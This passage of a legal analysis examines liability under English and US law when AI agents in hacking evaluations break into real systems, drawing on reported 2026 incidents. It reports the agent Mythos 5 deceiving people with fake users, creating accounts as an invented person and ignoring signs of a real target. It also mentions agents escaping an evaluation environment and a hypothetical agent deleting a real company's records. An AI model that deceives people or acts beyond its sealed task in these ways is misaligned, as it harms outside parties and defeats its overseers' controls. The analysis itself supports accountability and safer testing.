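The UKJT's final statement on AI harms, published in July 2026, concluded that English law can mostly deal with them without special legislation, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, although they have often cited the group's earlier ones, as Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* points out. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that the statement also says developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream.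 That is little help to a developer running its own hacking test, because an attack on the wrong system is an obvious risk.

The best analogy for an evaluator's duty to outside parties is a 1970 case in which the House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable to yacht owners. Guards had left young offenders unsupervised at an island camp, and the offenders escaped and damaged the boats. The Home Office had control over people it knew might run away, and the yachts were in their path. An evaluator has even more control over its agents. But the yacht owners suffered physical damage to nearby property, whereas an agent can reach anyone with an internet connection, and courts are wary of imposing duties to an unlimited class of people.

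Loss is the harder element because English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or damage to property. If an agent copies a database and leaves it intact, the owner may pay investigators and lose customers even though no property was damaged. If the agent deletes records, the owner can argue that the deletion is property damage and that it caused the cost of restoring them, but English law is unsettled on whether data counts as property for this purpose. California courts also generally refuse to compensate purely economic losses from accidents.

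A victim can sue under the CFAA if their losses reach $5,000 in a year, and those losses include the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring data. But the victim must first prove a violation, which requires intentional access, and the statute bars civil claims for negligent software design. Negligence law covers accidental access but may not cover the clean-up costs.

Individuals whom an agent deceives have weaker legal claims. Sinan Can Demir, the student who exposed Mythos 5's malicious code, lost time and was publicly contradicted by fake users. Negligence law does not normally compensate people for annoyance or lost free time, but data protection law might. UK law allows compensation for distress when an organisation misuses personal data, and claimants can live abroad if the organisation is based in the UK. AISI could reply that it never decided to collect the data its agent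 gathered on the maintainers, and no court has decided whether an agent's choices count as its operator's for this purpose.

### Contracts and platform terms

A contract between a developer and a contractor can determine which of them ultimately pays. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover certain losses of the other, often up to a limit. For example, a contractor might promise that its environments are offline and agree to indemnify the developer if they are not. The contracts between Irregular and the developers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who would pay for the 2026 break-ins.

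An indemnity does not reduce what either company owes the victim. It can also become worthless if the company that gave it can't pay. A developer that shifts all the risk to a small contractor may therefore still have to compensate the victim itself.

Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate basis for a legal claim in AISI's case, since GitHub reportedly confirmed a violation. Under GitHub's terms, a human must create each account and is responsible for an automated account's actions. Mythos 5 opened its accounts without anyone at AISI agreeing to the terms. AISI might argue that it never entered a contract, but American states generally recognise contracts made by automated "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed them. Legislators wrote those rules for simpler programs, and it is uncertain how they apply to an agent that signs up as a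 person it invented.

Even a clear breach of contract would help GitHub more than it would help the maintainer, who has no contract with AISI. GitHub's costs were probably modest.

A recent dispute over website access also gives victims limited help. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's shopping agent kept entering customers' Amazon accounts after Amazon had told it to stop. A trial court sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage, but an appeals court ruled on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the CFAA, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Perplexity's agent was acting for customers who had given it their passwords, whereas the agents in the 2026 break-ins had no such permission.

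### A real company with a fictional name

Suppose a contractor builds a simulated network for a hacking test and names the fictional target after a real company's domain. The contractor also mistakenly leaves the network connected to the internet. The developer supplies the model, switches off the cyber classifiers and states in the prompt that there is no internet access. A separate organisation, the user, starts the run and does not watch it. The agent finds the real company, guesses a weak password and deletes records. In Anthropic's own cases, the developer was also the user.

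| Party | Argument that it was at fault | Its best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | It left the connection on and did not check the name | The developer had its own chance to check, and the model should have stopped |
| Developer | It told the agent something false, and trained a model that attacked a real company | It relied on a specialist to supply a sealed environment |
| User | It started a hacking agent and left it unsupervised | It relied on both companies and could not inspect their work |

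The contractor is in the weakest position. Internet standards reserve names such as example.com, and endings such as .test, so that people can use them without reaching anyone real. Using them takes almost no effort, so the failure to do so is hard to excuse. The contractor might argue that the model's decision to attack broke the chain of causation. Another person's free choice can break that chain, but the model is not a person, and the environment was sealed to keep a hacking agent away from outsiders.

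The developer's reliance on a specialist is a real defence, because English law does not usually make a client liable for an independent contractor's negligence. There are exceptions for duties that a client cannot delegate. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UKJT's final statement discusses these exceptions in more detail than its draft. But the victim can also rely on the developer's own conduct, since it wrote the false sentence in the prompt and disabled the classifiers. Evidence that its model ignored signs of a real target, as Mythos 5 did, would also count against the developer if it knew of this tendency before the test.

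Switching off a model's classifiers should raise the standard of care for the rest of the test, especially the internet connection. A court should be careful about treating their removal alone as negligent, because that would make nearly every capability test negligent.

The user's liability depends on what it could find out about the environment. A government institute with its own security staff should probably have asked for proof that the environment was sealed. A small research group that could only start runs through a web page could argue that it had no practical way to check.

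Suppose the company spends $60,000 on investigators, $25,000 on restoring records and $15,000 on staff time, and an English court accepts all of it as recoverable. The court reduces the $100,000 by a fifth because of the weak password. It finds all three parties negligent and assigns 50% of the fault to the contractor, 35% to the developer and 15% to the user. The company can collect the full $80,000 from any one of them, and would most likely pursue the developer, which has the most money. The others would then contribute, so the contractor would finally pay $40,000, the developer $28,000 and the user $12,000, unless an indemnity changed those shares. The percentages are invented, since no court has had to choose them, but the rule that lets the company collect everything from one defendant is well established.

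### Suing a government institute

Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people can sue the British government for wrongs by its servants or agents, broadly as they would sue a private employer. "Agents" here means people or organisations, so a claimant would still have to identify negligent conduct by staff. AISI is part of a department and has no separate legal personality, so the claim would be against the department.

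In a negligence claim, the open connection, the missing instructions and OpenAI's recent warning would count against AISI on breach of duty. Its quick response would count in its favour. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day of the alarm. But a maintainer whose property wasn't damaged would have little to claim in negligence anyway.

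Criminal liability is less clear. British statutes normally bind the Crown only if Parliament made that clear. Officials have no general immunity from prosecution, but they could argue, like anyone else, that they did not intend unauthorised access.

A victim in the US who sued AISI there would probably fail, because foreign governments are immune from suit with limited exceptions. The exception for injuries and property damage does not cover claims based on deceit, and Mythos 5 acted mostly through deceit. In 2017 a federal appeals court also refused to hear a claim against Ethiopia over spyware on a computer in Maryland, because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. A different exception covers commercial activity, and a claimant might argue that it applies to AISI's use of GitHub, but that argument is untested on facts like these. Suing in England would be safer.

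If CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the American testing centre, causes harm, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows some negligence claims against the US government, but not claims based on policy judgments, deceit or the negligence of independent contractors. A decision to permit internet access to make a test realistic might count as a policy judgment, but ignoring a mandatory rule to check the connection would not. Perversely, an agency with clear safety rules can therefore be easier to sue than one without them.

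Cohen and colleagues advise companies that run evaluations to record each decision to lower a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can help defend against a charge of recklessness. The record also proves that the company knew about the risk, but it is still worth keeping. A company that considered the danger and took precautions is in a better position than one that cannot show it considered the danger at all.

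### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. He also proposed that the law require developers to carry insurance.

American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that cause physical harm and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Anthropic says a properly isolated environment would have prevented its incidents, which points towards ordinary negligence. The Hugging Face escape fits strict liability better because the agents got out through an unknown flaw, though the harm was not physical.

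European law offers little more for now. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*. A separate product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not require proof of fault, but only individuals can claim under it. A company could not use it if an agent damaged its customer database, and a model still in pre-release testing may not count as being on the market.

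The objection to strict liability is that it would punish careful evaluators along with careless ones, and some would stop testing. How serious this is depends on how much they would have to pay. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 runs. If each cost its victims $100,000, the average liability would be about $2 per run, or roughly $1,000 a year for a group that did 500 runs, which should not stop anyone from testing. If AISI's test had caused one $100,000 loss in its 122 runs, the average would have been about $820 per run, or $410,000 a year for the same group. One test is a poor basis for pricing, but the comparison suggests that strict liability would mostly discourage open internet access and leave sealed tests affordable.

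Rare disasters are a more serious problem. A malicious update to a popular program could affect thousands of companies, and no university could pay for that. Insurers might refuse to cover it or charge a great deal, because they have almost no past claims to base a price on. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI at the start of 2026. If insurance were compulsory, anyone who could not buy it would in effect be banned from testing agents.

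Nuclear law makes operators strictly liable for accidents, requires them to have insurance and, in many countries, caps what they owe. A similar scheme for cyber evaluations could make the developer liable to outside parties up to a fixed amount, whoever ran the test. The developer could then recover money from an evaluator that had ignored agreed controls. The developer can spread the cost over its revenue, and a small evaluator would not have to insure against a catastrophe. In return, the developer would probably demand more control over the tests, which could make evaluators less independent.

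Tucker reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it. An exemption would let labs test without fear of being sued, but victims would have to pay for the damage even when a test was careless.
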